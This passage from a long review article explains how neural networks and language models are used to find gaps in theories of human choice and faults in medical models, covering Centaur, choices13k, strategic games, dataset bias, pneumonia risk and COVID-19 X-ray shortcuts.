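The result for criminals is the best supported. Participants saved them 9 to 24 percentage points less often than they saved a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man in the same position, though most still chose the criminal over the dog. In the third experiment, when there was no signal, 14% of participants saved a man in the car's path over a woman, compared with a midpoint of 25% between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. Women in the car's path were saved at roughly the midpoint rate.

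The evidence about children is weaker. The researchers did not find one of the effects they predicted, and they found an effect where they expected none. Only one of the twelve tests would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple testing.

These experiments tested the patterns but not the explanations for them. For example, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children because children may not know they are doing wrong, as the law often assumes, but no experiment varied what the children knew. The participants were new, but the researchers created the dilemmas with the Moral Machine's own design tool, so the effects might not carry over to other kinds of moral questions.

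Agrawal and colleagues also argue that having a person name each pattern protects the theory from shortcuts like the hospital marks in the pneumonia study. This works only if the artefact looks meaningless, and a psychologist could easily find a meaning for one that involved age or sex. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the new experiments.

### Automating the search

The procedure needs a huge data set for each task, and a person has to study the residuals until they find a pattern. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) call this the "method of staring". Their system, ASMR, replaces the task-specific network with Centaur and the person with a language model.

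*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model further trained on Psych-101, a collection of written transcripts of psychology experiments. According to the paper, Psych-101 covers more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next response from the transcript up to that point. It can therefore act as a reference model for an experiment with far too little data to train a network.

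The test case for ASMR was an experiment in which people chose the better of two fictitious products 96 times. Four experts had approved or rejected each product. When an expert approved only one of the two, that product was better 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the time, depending on the expert. Centaur's makers had already worked on this task by hand, starting with the rule that people choose the product with more approvals and use the best expert to break ties. In the responses that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, people chose the product with fewer approvals because a better expert backed it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, counting approvals and following the best expert, lowered the AIC from 181.7 to 71.7.

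ASMR started from three standard theories. In take-the-best, people follow the most reliable expert who distinguishes between the products. In equal weighting they count approvals, and in the weighted additive strategy they count them in proportion to reliability. The system fitted the theory to each participant and compared it with Centaur on every trial. It flagged the trials where

ln P(response | Centaur) − ln P(response | theory) ≥ 0.05

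and sent them, with the theory's program code, to the language model Qwen3-32B, which rewrote the code. This happened five times in each of ten runs per starting theory. The threshold is loose. Since e^0.05 is about 1.05, a trial qualified if the theory gave the actual response a probability of 60% and Centaur gave it just over 63%.

The resulting theories had an average AIC of 80.72, with a standard deviation of 17.05 across runs. Centaur's AIC was 72.5, and the best theory's was 71.73. One of the best-scoring theories gives extra weight to the most reliable expert, which places it between take-the-best and the weighted additive strategy. Several other runs produced the same idea.

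This is a good result for a system that had no human help after the start, but the best score is the lowest of 30 runs. The AIC penalizes a theory for its fitted parameters but not for the number of programs the language model tried. Binz and colleagues say that the theories reach the noise ceiling, but they compare them with Centaur, which only estimates that ceiling. They also cite earlier work on strategies between these two, so the idea may partly come from Qwen's training data. They did not run new experiments, the last step of the original procedure.

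### The dispute over Centaur

Only some criticisms of Centaur matter for its use as a reference model. One complaint is that it explains nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that similar behaviour alone cannot show that a system works like a mind. Both points count against treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. In regret minimization, however, the readable theory provides the explanation, and Centaur only has to predict well for the right reasons.

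*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) reports that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. In a news article, O'Grady (2025) notes that it recalls far more digits than people can and gives superhuman reaction times. A psychologist who used Centaur as the reference in a memory experiment might therefore "correct" a theory that was right about the limits of memory.

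The criticism most relevant to ASMR is that Centaur relies on a shortcut. People's choices often depend on their earlier ones, and Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. It beat specialised psychological models even without a description of the task. Suppose Centaur predicts that people will repeat their last answer, and the theory ignores past answers. The largest gaps will then be on trials where people did repeat themselves, and the language model will probably add a habit term to the theory. People may well have such a habit, but the term doesn't explain how they weigh the experts.

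Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it fitted people best. It still beat the specialised models on all four when the instructions were removed, and when they were replaced with an order to answer "J" every time. With only the past choices left, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions. But the participants never saw the order to answer "J", so ignoring it was the right way to predict their choices. Centaur's fit also got significantly worse in every condition, so it was using some of the removed text.

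A model can also predict well without being able to behave like a person. If someone chooses one option 50 times and then, after the rewards change, the other option 50 times, a model that always repeats the person's last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials that have a previous choice. But if the model generated the choices itself, it would never switch. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur generate its own choices in a task like this, and in some runs it never adapted to the change. In a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model both predicted people better and behaved more like them than Centaur did. Regret minimization needs only prediction, so the failure to adapt doesn't rule Centaur out, but it does suggest that Centaur's predictions just after a change deserve little trust.

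The most thorough reply to the shortcut charge comes from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the transcripts in 27 experiments. They measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − loss after removal) / (ln k − original loss)

where the loss is the average of −ln P(response) and k is the number of possible responses, so that guessing has a loss of ln k. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

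| What the model received | R |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with stimuli and feedback replaced by phrases such as "a shape" | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and past choices only | −0.26 |

On average, then, past choices were not enough. Oh and Gobet did reproduce the success of past choices alone on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, so those tasks were unrepresentative. A model that only lacked information could guess and score zero, so a model with a negative score must have made confident but wrong predictions, probably in part because it had never seen transcripts with such gaps. Retraining the models on the reduced transcripts would therefore measure more cleanly how much each part contributes. Another limitation is that the tests used smaller relatives of Centaur rather than Centaur itself.

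Such models may predict less well outside the kinds of experiment they were trained on. On new participants in familiar experiments, eight comparable models had losses within 0.028 of one another and similar to Centaur's. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, their losses differed by up to 0.244, and only three of all fourteen models beat the best language model without any psychological training. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models can estimate the noise ceiling for kinds of experiment in Psych-101, but that nobody has validated them for other kinds. Centaur's makers are more optimistic. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur improved the prediction of responses on new tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is evidence that Centaur generalises to some extent, but it does not show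 that its predictions are close to the best possible.

The product experiment is in the safer range, because Centaur's training included the task but not the participants whom ASMR analysed. A psychologist could make the comparison safer by first adding a term for repeating past choices to the theory, so that the remaining gaps are more likely to concern the products. Small models do about as well as Centaur on familiar experiments, so the psychologist could also train several and pursue only the gaps that appear when the theory is compared with each of them. For an unfamiliar kind of experiment, it would be better to collect enough data to train a dedicated network, or to ask enough people about each case that the psychologist can find the gaps directly from the data.

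## Building a readable theory of behaviour and testing it on other data

Regret minimization shows where a theory's predictions go wrong, but someone then has to think of a repair. Psychologists can instead put a network inside the theory, keeping the parts they trust and letting the network learn only the part they doubt. If the predictions improve, the old version of that part was too restrictive. The learned version is often simple enough to plot as a curve.

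### Relaxing a theory of gambles

Peterson and colleagues took this route in 2021 with problems from choices13k, a collection that Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues introduced in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019). They started from the formula behind most theories of risky choice, which gives gamble A the value

V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ)π(pᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a possible payoff and pᵢ its probability, u is how much the payoff matters to the person, and π is how much weight the person gives to the probability. In expected utility theory, u is curved and probabilities are used unchanged, while in prospect theory both u and π are curved. Theorists had proposed many curves for u and π. Peterson and colleagues used networks to learn the curves, then gradually loosened the constraints on them.

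| What the networks could learn | Agreement with the majority choice |
|---|---|
| The curve u | 81.4% |
| The curves u and π | 82.3% |
| Any function of both gambles | 84.8% |
| When to use each of two u curves and two π curves | 84.2% |

The learned u looked much like the curves theorists had drawn by hand, so the shape of the curves was not the theories' problem. The researchers next let u depend on other payoffs as well. Adding those in the same gamble helped only slightly, but adding those in the rival gamble helped a lot.

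The last row is the theory they ended up with, the "mixture of theories". Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, a 2024 overview, write its formula in essence as

V(A) = Σᵢ [Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ(xᵢ)] [Σₖ bₖπₖ(pᵢ)]

One utility function u treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives more weight to losses. One probability weighting function π leaves probabilities unchanged, and the other exaggerates small ones. For each problem, a network takes both gambles as input and sets the weights a and b. If one gamble is plainly better than the other, the theory instead replaces the formula with a learned probability that people will choose the worse one, which is the same for all such problems.

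The four curves are easy to read, but the network that selects among them is still opaque. The researchers could identify only which properties of a problem best predicted the network's choice of u, mainly the largest and smallest payoffs and how much the payoffs vary.

### Games, and how complete a theory is

Zhu and colleagues applied the same idea to strategic games. In each game, a participant picks row A or B, an opponent picks column C or D, and the two choices together determine what each player earns. A program generated 1,208 games, which make 2,416 decision problems because each game has two sides. The 4,673 participants, recruited through the website Prolific, each played 20 games, for a total of 93,460 decisions. They faced a new opponent in every game and didn't see any results until the end.

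Suppose row A pays you 17 if the opponent picks C and 30 if the opponent picks D, while row B pays 34 or 15. If you expect the opponent to pick at random, A is worth 23.5 on average and B is worth 24.5, so you lean slightly towards B. If you think one step further and notice that the opponent does better with C, B looks much better, at 34 against 17. Behavioural theories of games therefore include the number of steps that people think ahead. They also include noise:

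P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[EU(A) − EU(B)]))

EU is the expected payoff, adjusted for dislike of risk. When η is 0, people choose at random, and when it is very large, they always take the option that seems better. A second η describes how reliably people expect their opponents to choose.

To score a theory, Zhu and colleagues compared it with random guessing and with an unrestricted network trained on the same data. If E is the prediction error,

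completeness = (E_random − E_theory) / (E_random − E_network)

For example, if guessing has an error of 100, the network 20 and the theory 36, the theory's completeness is 64/80, or 80%.

| Theory | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's | 22% |
| One step of thinking, noise and dislike of risk, with the same settings in every game | 82% |
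| Two steps, with separate noise for oneself and the opponent, and the same settings in every game | 86% |
| The same, but a network sets both noise levels for each game | 96% |
| The same, but a network also sets the mix of steps | 97% |

The third and fourth rows make a cleaner comparison than the rise from 82% that Zhu and colleagues emphasise, because they differ only in whether noise varies between games. Letting it vary closes most of the remaining gap, so the theory's main error was the assumption that people are equally error-prone in every game. In the fitted theory, the average η is 9.28 for people's own choices and 1.09 for the choices they expect from their opponents, so people acted as if their opponents responded to payoffs much less reliably than they themselves did.

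Completeness measures how close a theory comes to the network's accuracy, which may itself be some way below the noise ceiling. If a perfect model in the example above had an error of 10, the theory would have captured only 64/90, or 71%, of what was predictable. The network is still a sensible benchmark here because only about 39 people faced each problem, so a recorded proportion can have a standard error of 8 percentage points.

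### From a network's settings to a measure of complexity

To explain why noise varies between games, Zhu and colleagues fitted a Lasso to predict the noise level that the network had set for each game from properties of the payoffs. The useful properties included how many steps of reasoning lead to the equilibrium, how hard it is to weigh one row's advantages against the other's, and how unequal the players' payoffs are. The weighted sum of these properties is their index of complexity, which anyone can compute for a new game without the network.

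They then ran a preregistered experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants. The index correlated at 0.23 with how long people took and at 0.24 with how unsure they said they were of having made their best choice, which means it accounts for only 5% and 6% of the variation. Averages over about 40 people are noisy, which weakens any correlation, but the index clearly leaves out much of what makes a game feel hard. The choices themselves support the theory better. In both experiments, a given difference in expected payoff affected choices less in complex games than in simple ones, as the theory predicts.

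The same program generated the old and new games, and it discarded every game without an equilibrium in fixed choices. This excluded games like a penalty kick, where a player who always makes the same choice loses, so the index may not work for them.

### Theories written by language models

In both of these projects, researchers chose which part of the theory to leave flexible. Since 2025, language models have also written whole theories of behaviour as short programs. Each program predicts a person's next choice from earlier ones, and ordinary software fits the program's parameters and scores it. The language model then receives the best programs as examples to improve on. GeCCo and CogFunSearch, both from 2025, work roughly this way.

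Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, object that these systems judge programs mostly by how well they fit the data. Their own system, DisCo, adds two checks. The first rejects any program that uses the choice it is supposed to predict, or anything that happens later. To test this, the software scrambles the later data and checks whether the prediction changes. A program can break this rule by accident. In Python, item −1 of a list is the last item, so a program that looks one trial back from the first trial reads data from the last trial.

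On a planning task, programs from searches with neither check had an average BIC of 158, with a standard deviation of 66 between runs. The BIC resembles the AIC but usually penalises extra parameters more, and lower is better. With the cheating check alone, the average rose to 218 and the standard deviation fell to 3. The lower average without checks was probably an artefact, since 17.8% of the programs those searches accepted gave different answers to identical inputs and 2.5% used the choice they were predicting.

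The second check is whether the data can determine a theory's parameters. Suppose a theory multiplies each reward by a sensitivity ρ, and choices depend on the result multiplied by a consistency β. Only the product βρ affects behaviour, so a person with β = 2 and ρ = 3 is indistinguishable from one with β = 3 and ρ = 2, and the data can't show which of them is more consistent or more sensitive. When DisCo finds parameters that are strongly correlated or barely vary between people, it prompts the language model for a simpler program and keeps that program if it scores about as well. Psychologists can test more directly whether parameters can be determined by simulating choices with known values and checking whether the fitting procedure recovers them.

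A program may also be too long to count as readable. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this. Their language model wrote an 865-line program that computes image features for predicting brain responses. Fresh sessions of a language model then rebuilt the program from a 185-word summary. The rebuilt versions' predictions correlated at 0.451 with the recorded responses, compared with 0.488 for the original, so a short description captures most of what the program does. Rebuilding with no summary is a useful control, because language models already know a lot about vision. The program also beat earlier readable models on brain recordings from another data set. Researchers could test theories of choice in the same two ways, by rebuilding them from a summary and by trying them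 on other data.

When such a search fails, a good readable theory may still exist, and Reichman and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Suppose someone buys a car if it has at least three features from a private list. Finding rules of this kind from examples is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. If each feature can have any numerical weight, it is easy to find a rule that predicts the purchases equally well, but that rule may not reveal the list.

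### Different theories of the same choices

Even when a theory passes these checks, other theories may also fit the data. One of DisCo's tasks had three options, one of which paid off 80% of the time and the others 20%, and the best option changed every 15 trials. In the standard theory, people learn at different speeds from good and bad outcomes. DisCo found a theory with a single learning speed, in which people gradually forget the value of options they haven't chosen. Its best programs scored about 70, against 76 for the standard theory. A psychiatrist might call the same patient oversensitive to bad outcomes under the standard theory and forgetful under DisCo's.

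A difference of a few BIC points is a weak basis for that kind of judgment. A new experiment would be more informative, because the forgetting theory makes a distinctive prediction. After a change, the longer people have gone without choosing the newly best option, the slower they should be to return to it.

Another way to separate theories is to collect a different kind of data. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, asked 72 people to say what they were thinking before each of 19 choices between gambles. For each participant, they ran GeCCo ten times with the choices alone and ten times with the spoken reasoning added. They scored the programs on ten choices that the language model had not received. The best program scored better with the spoken reasoning for 59.7% of participants, and the average improvement was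 statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted the programs into families by their structure. Programs in one family work out an overall value for each gamble before comparing them. Those in another explicitly compute the difference between the gambles' values, and those in a third apply if-then rules. Adding the spoken reasoning changed the family of the best program for 69.4% of participants. Where the best program had computed a difference, the most common change was to the family that values each gamble first.

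This shows how little nine or ten choices can reveal about the process behind them. It is less clear that the new families are the right ones. Repeating the search with the same choices might also have changed the family for many participants, and the paper gives no figure for how often that happens. The first two families can even be the same theory in different notation, because

e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[U(A) − U(B)]))

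The left side values each gamble separately, and the right side takes the difference. If both use the same U, they give identical predictions for every possible choice. No amount of data on choices could tell them apart, though response times or eye movements might. For predicting choices this doesn't matter. A psychologist who wants to describe the steps of thought needs those other kinds of data, or should claim only what the equivalent theories have in common. (The language models behind DisCo and the think-aloud study date from 2024, so newer ones may search more thoroughly, but they cannot get round this limit.)

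### A network that failed on another data set

A theory can also fit its data well but mislead because of where the data came from. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt compared choices13k, which was collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with CPC15, a much smaller dataset for which 446 people faced 150 problems of the same general kind in university laboratories in Israel.

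A network cannot learn much from 150 problems, so the researchers used a method from Bourgin and colleagues: they first trained the network to imitate BEAST, a psychological theory, on about 100,000 artificial problems, then adjusted it to the laboratory choices. The table shows the squared error of the predicted proportions, multiplied by 100, on problems held out of training.

| Model | Laboratory problems | choices13k problems |
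|---|---|---|
| Network trained on laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| The same network, with guessing and noise added | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Network trained on choices13k | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Network trained on BEAST, then on choices13k | 1.38 | 1.00 |

An error of 0.53 corresponds to being about 7 percentage points off, and 2.77 to about 17. Some of this difference comes from chance, because about 20 people faced each choices13k problem, compared with an average of 89 in the laboratory. Chance alone could add up to 1.25 to the error on choices13k, but only 0.28 in the laboratory. But it affects every model's score on the choices13k problems equally, so it cannot explain why the laboratory network scored 2.77 there and the network trained on choices13k scored 1.30. The two groups of people had behaved differently, so the choices13k network also did worse on the laboratory problems, with over three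 times the laboratory network's error despite training on far more data.

Training first on BEAST improved the transfer from choices13k to the laboratory, from 1.94 to 1.38. But BEAST had an unfair advantage because it had been fitted to laboratory choices from CPC15, so the improvement doesn't show that a good theory protects against the quirks of a data set.

### Finding the cause

The two collections have few problems in common, so the researchers could not compare people's choices directly. Instead, they gave the choices13k problems to both networks and looked for properties that predicted where the networks disagreed. The raw payoffs, probabilities and other basic descriptions explained only 12% of the variation in the disagreement. Adding simple derived quantities, such as the difference in average payoff, raised this to 49%, and adding features from psychological research raised it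 to 58%.

The most informative features all measured how clearly one gamble was better than the other. One of them was stochastic dominance, which means that one gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount, and a better chance for some amounts. In the paper's example, the probabilities are:

| | $12 | $14 | $90 | $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 5% | 5% | – | 90% |
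| Gamble B | 10% | – | 5% | 85% |

Gamble A dominates B because it has a better chance of paying at least $14 (95% against 90%) and at least $96 (90% against 85%), and an equal chance of paying at least $90. B may still look attractive because it offers $90 where A offers $14. The share of people who chose the dominant gamble was nearly always between 84% and 100% in the laboratory, while in choices13k it ranged from 62% to 97%.

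The researchers also applied SHAP to the disagreement between the networks. It gave most of the credit to the six basic numbers that describe the payoffs and probabilities, and did not lead straightforwardly to dominance. SHAP can only divide credit among the inputs a network receives, and dominance depends on all the payoffs and probabilities together. The researchers found the cause because earlier psychologists had named the relevant concept and worked out how to compute it.

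Since online participants' choices were closer to an even split, the researchers suspected noise. They took the laboratory network's prediction p and changed it in two steps:

p₁ = pᶠ / (pᶠ + (1 − p)ᶠ)
prediction = g/2 + (1 − g)p₁

The first step weakens every preference if f is below 1. The second assumes that a share g of participants guess. The best fit had f = 0.62 and g = 0.28, which turns a prediction of 95% into 76%, and 60% into 55%. The two steps reduced the error on choices13k from 2.77 to 1.53, closing most of the gap to the networks trained on that dataset. The researchers chose f and g using other choices13k problems, so 1.53 is not a pure transfer score, although two parameters are too few to fit thousands of problems individually.

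The data contain only the proportion of people who chose each gamble, so the fit cannot distinguish 28% of the participants guessing from everyone guessing 28% of the time. The cause of the noise is also uncertain. Online participants earned $0.75 plus a bonus and made 10 choices per problem, while the laboratory students earned about 45 shekels on average and made 25. According to the paper, laboratories may not always be the better source, since Mechanical Turk workers have done better than laboratory participants on at least one test of attention.

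### What this means for the theory of gambles

The mixture of theories uses a fixed probability that people will choose a plainly inferior gamble. That probability now looks suspect because it may reflect how carefully people on one website read the question.

It is harder to test whether people value a gamble differently depending on the other gamble offered, because guessing can produce the same pattern of choices. Suppose people value each gamble separately, and would choose A over B 88% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The odds multiply in a theory with separate values, so they would choose A over C 98% of the time. If 28% of people guess, the recorded figures are 77%, 77% and 85%. A theory with separate values and no guessing, fitted to the first two figures, predicts 92% for the third. A network that receives both gambles at once would predict the correct 85%, which would look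 like evidence that people compare the gambles.

Some of the context effect is probably real, though. Guessing moves proportions towards 50% but never changes which gamble the majority prefers, and the unrestricted network also predicted the majority's choice more often than prospect theory did. Adding a guessing term to prospect theory before making it more flexible in any other way would show how much of the effect is real.

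The size of choices13k did not prevent this, because more participants reduce random scatter but not a tendency that most of them share. A more accurate network learns that tendency more precisely, and people's choices on held-out problems from the same collection show it too. Peterson and colleagues replicated their main findings with new participants on 1,000 further problems, but they recruited these participants on Prolific, another website where people answer questions for small payments.

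Peterson and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. Three of them wrote the overview by Reichman and colleagues, which discusses a related choice in designing such studies. The laboratory researchers collected many responses to each problem, while Peterson and colleagues collected fewer responses to many more. The overview calls the best balance an open question.

Giving some of the online problems to people in a laboratory would be an inexpensive precaution. With 50 people in each setting, one problem would usually be enough to detect a fall from 95% to 76%. The same precaution would be worthwhile for the games, because Zhu and colleagues recruited on Prolific for both experiments. If people with more money at stake made far fewer errors in complex games, the index would still describe what makes a game hard, but the theory would need different noise levels for them.

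## Checking a diagnostic model against medical knowledge

In medicine, unlike in the study of choice, existing knowledge is usually a better guide than the model, so an unexpected dependence is more likely to be a fault than a discovery. A hospital can look for faults as follows:

1. Before looking at any explanation, list the signals that should affect the output, with their direction, and the signals that should not.
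2. Change or remove each signal, leave the rest of the case alone, and measure how far the output moves. Make random changes of the same size for comparison.
3. Repair the model or its data.
4. Repeat the interventions on the repaired model, and test it on data from another source.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes the second step for a network that recognises cars. Photographs of cars often show a highway, so the network may rely on the road. Replacing the background, or deleting the car and keeping the road, shows whether it does.

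The list in the first step depends on what the hospital will use the model for. A signal can be good for one purpose and dangerous for another, as asthma was in a model of pneumonia risk.

### A risk model that doctors can read

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one data set, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But one of the less accurate methods produced readable rules, and according to one of them, asthma lowered the risk of death.

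The pattern was real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The trouble is that the records answer a different question from the one that triage asks:

what the model learns: P(death | patient's features, the care such patients usually got)
what triage needs: P(death | patient's features, sent home)

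For most features, the two probabilities rise and fall together. For asthma they diverge, because the first is low only as a result of care that patients would lose if the hospital followed the model. An insurer could safely use the asthma pattern to forecast deaths under current care, but it would be unsafe for a hospital to use it to decide whom to send home.

The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and the project's researchers knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the networks anyway, because they could not tell what else was wrong with them. Pregnant women, for example, might also get more aggressive care, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one number.

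Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of these patients with a glass-box model that is more flexible than logistic regression. It adds up one curve for each feature and a few surfaces for pairs of features:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. Here the software built each curve from many small decision trees. Once it had the best model without pairs, it ranked all 1,035 pairs of the 46 features by how much of the remaining error they explained, and added the top ten. It repeated the training on 100 resampled versions of the data, which gave each curve a rough error band. Finally, it shifted every curve so its average over the training patients was zero.

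The resulting model had an AUC of 0.858 on 4,352 held-out patients. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and two opaque methods that combine many trees scored 0.846 and 0.849. The networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression on these data by about 0.02, so making the model readable reduced accuracy only a little, if at all.

Doctors can go through the model's 56 curves and surfaces one at a time. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed the last two effects. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get earlier and more aggressive care.

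The curve for heart rate exposed a problem in the data. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. For 91% of patients, the recorded rate was 0, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. If a hospital entered a healthy rate of 80, the model would have no data to base its answer on.

Reading the curves still takes judgement. The risk rises suddenly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might change people's insurance or activity, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but the second jump could also be due to chance in the sample. A glass-box model can also be too large to read. The same method, applied to hospital readmissions, produced a model with over 4,000 terms. It was as accurate as the best opaque model, but so large that the researchers could show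 only the terms that mattered most for a particular patient. That helps a doctor question one prediction, but a fault that affects a rare kind of patient could go unnoticed for a long time.

### What editing a curve fixes

An expert can repair the asthma term by deleting or redrawing it. The illustrative numbers below are for a patient whose risk would be 10% apart from asthma. An asthmatic with the same features is assumed to have a 20% risk of dying if sent home.

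| Asthma term | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|
| −0.5, as learned | 6.3% |
| 0, deleted | 10% |
| +0.81, redrawn | 20% |

Deleting the term stops the model from lowering its predicted risk for asthmatics, but the model still understates their risk. Doctors have to provide the right value, because the records include too few asthmatics who went without intensive care to estimate it.

Deleting the term also differs from removing asthma from the data and retraining. After retraining, correlated features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease could absorb part of asthma's effect, and the model would again underestimate the risk for these patients. Deleting the term leaves the other curves unchanged, but they may already include some of the effect of the extra care, so someone has to check them too. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves depend on which other features are in the model,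 and that none of them should be read as causal.

Retesting on held-out records can't confirm that this fault has been repaired. The asthmatics in those records really did die less often, so a correctly repaired model will predict their deaths less accurately than the faulty one did. Data from another hospital will be just as misleading if that hospital also treats asthmatics aggressively. A trial that sent some asthmatics home at random would settle the matter but would be unethical. Medical knowledge therefore has to take priority over the test score in this case, which is reasonable only because doctors know both that asthma is dangerous and why the records suggest otherwise.

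The project found the asthma pattern in a model it did not need to deploy. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, recommends using readable models more generally to guide work with more complex ones. A team that prefers a network can fit an additive model to the same records just to look for faults in the data. This works best for tables of named features.

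### Interventions on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Many of these groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the hospital was a strong but imperfect clue to the diagnosis. In these COVID-19 datasets, the source always matched the diagnosis, so any visible difference between the two sources was a perfect shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020).

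They rebuilt such a network. Its 408 positive X-rays came from websites and the figures of scientific papers, and its 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. They also trained a network on what looked like a safer data set, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then tested each network on both data sets:

| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same data set | AUC on the other data set |
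|---|---|---|
| Positives from publications, negatives from the US | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Positives and negatives from the Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

On the other data set, the first network lost about half its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. Taking all the images from one region did not help, perhaps because the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times. Simpler networks showed the same drop. The drop also appeared in a test that counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it, so a difference in labelling probably does not explain it.

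Heat maps suggested which parts of the X-rays the networks were using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs but frequently highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. They also highlighted arrows drawn on the images, the image borders and the outline of the heart. The researchers then edited X-rays to test whether the networks relied on two of these features. For comparison, they made 1,000 edits of the same size with randomly chosen patches. The table shows the network's outputs for their example images, converted into probabilities of COVID-19.

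| Edit | Before | After | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a negative X-ray the side marker from a positive one | 0.0001% | 50% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Give a positive X-ray the side marker from a negative one | 99.995% | 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Move the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners | 0.001% | 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

All three effects are statistically significant, but they differ greatly in practical importance. The first marker moved the model from a confident negative to about even odds, while the second left the diagnosis unchanged. A heat map might highlight both markers equally. These results come from single images, so a hospital would want to repeat the edits on hundreds of X-rays and count how many diagnoses change.

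A transfer test can miss shortcuts that also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and the direction from which the machine took the X-ray, and these networks worked well on data from new hospitals too. If men were infected more often than women in both data sets, a COVID-19 network could score above chance on both by recognising men. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their COVID-19 networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. They measured the half that disappeared on outside data, but how much of the rest came from shortcuts is a guess, because they did not measure the contribution of sex or X-ray direction.

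### What heat maps and counterfactual images reveal

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but little about which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights a mole, the prediction might depend on the mole's shape, its colour or the lighting. A counterfactual image is the original image altered so that the prediction changes, and a doctor can compare the two.

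In the COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues trained one network to make negative X-rays look positive and another to do the reverse. They trained two more to distinguish the altered images from real ones, which forced the alterations to be realistic. Training also penalized failure to restore the original when an image was converted and then converted back, which discouraged needless changes. The altered X-rays had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also different side markers and borders.

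These generators learned from the X-rays alone, so their alterations showed what a classifier could use. The classifiers assigned most converted images to the new class, which means the alterations included much of what the classifiers actually used. But each conversion changed several things at once, so only the separate edits could show that the marker mattered by itself.

*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), a later study led by DeGrave and Lee, examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. This time a generative model altered each photograph until the classifier's prediction changed, and dermatologists described the differences in medical terms. The classifiers relied partly on patterns of pigment within the mole, which dermatologists also use, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin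 and the colour balance of the photograph, which should not matter.

Colour balance is a property of the whole picture, so no highlighted region could have revealed it. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* warns that heat maps may also lead people to overestimate a model through confirmation bias. A doctor who sees the tumour highlighted can easily assume the model uses the right feature of the tumour.

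| Question | Heat map | Counterfactual image |
|---|---|---|
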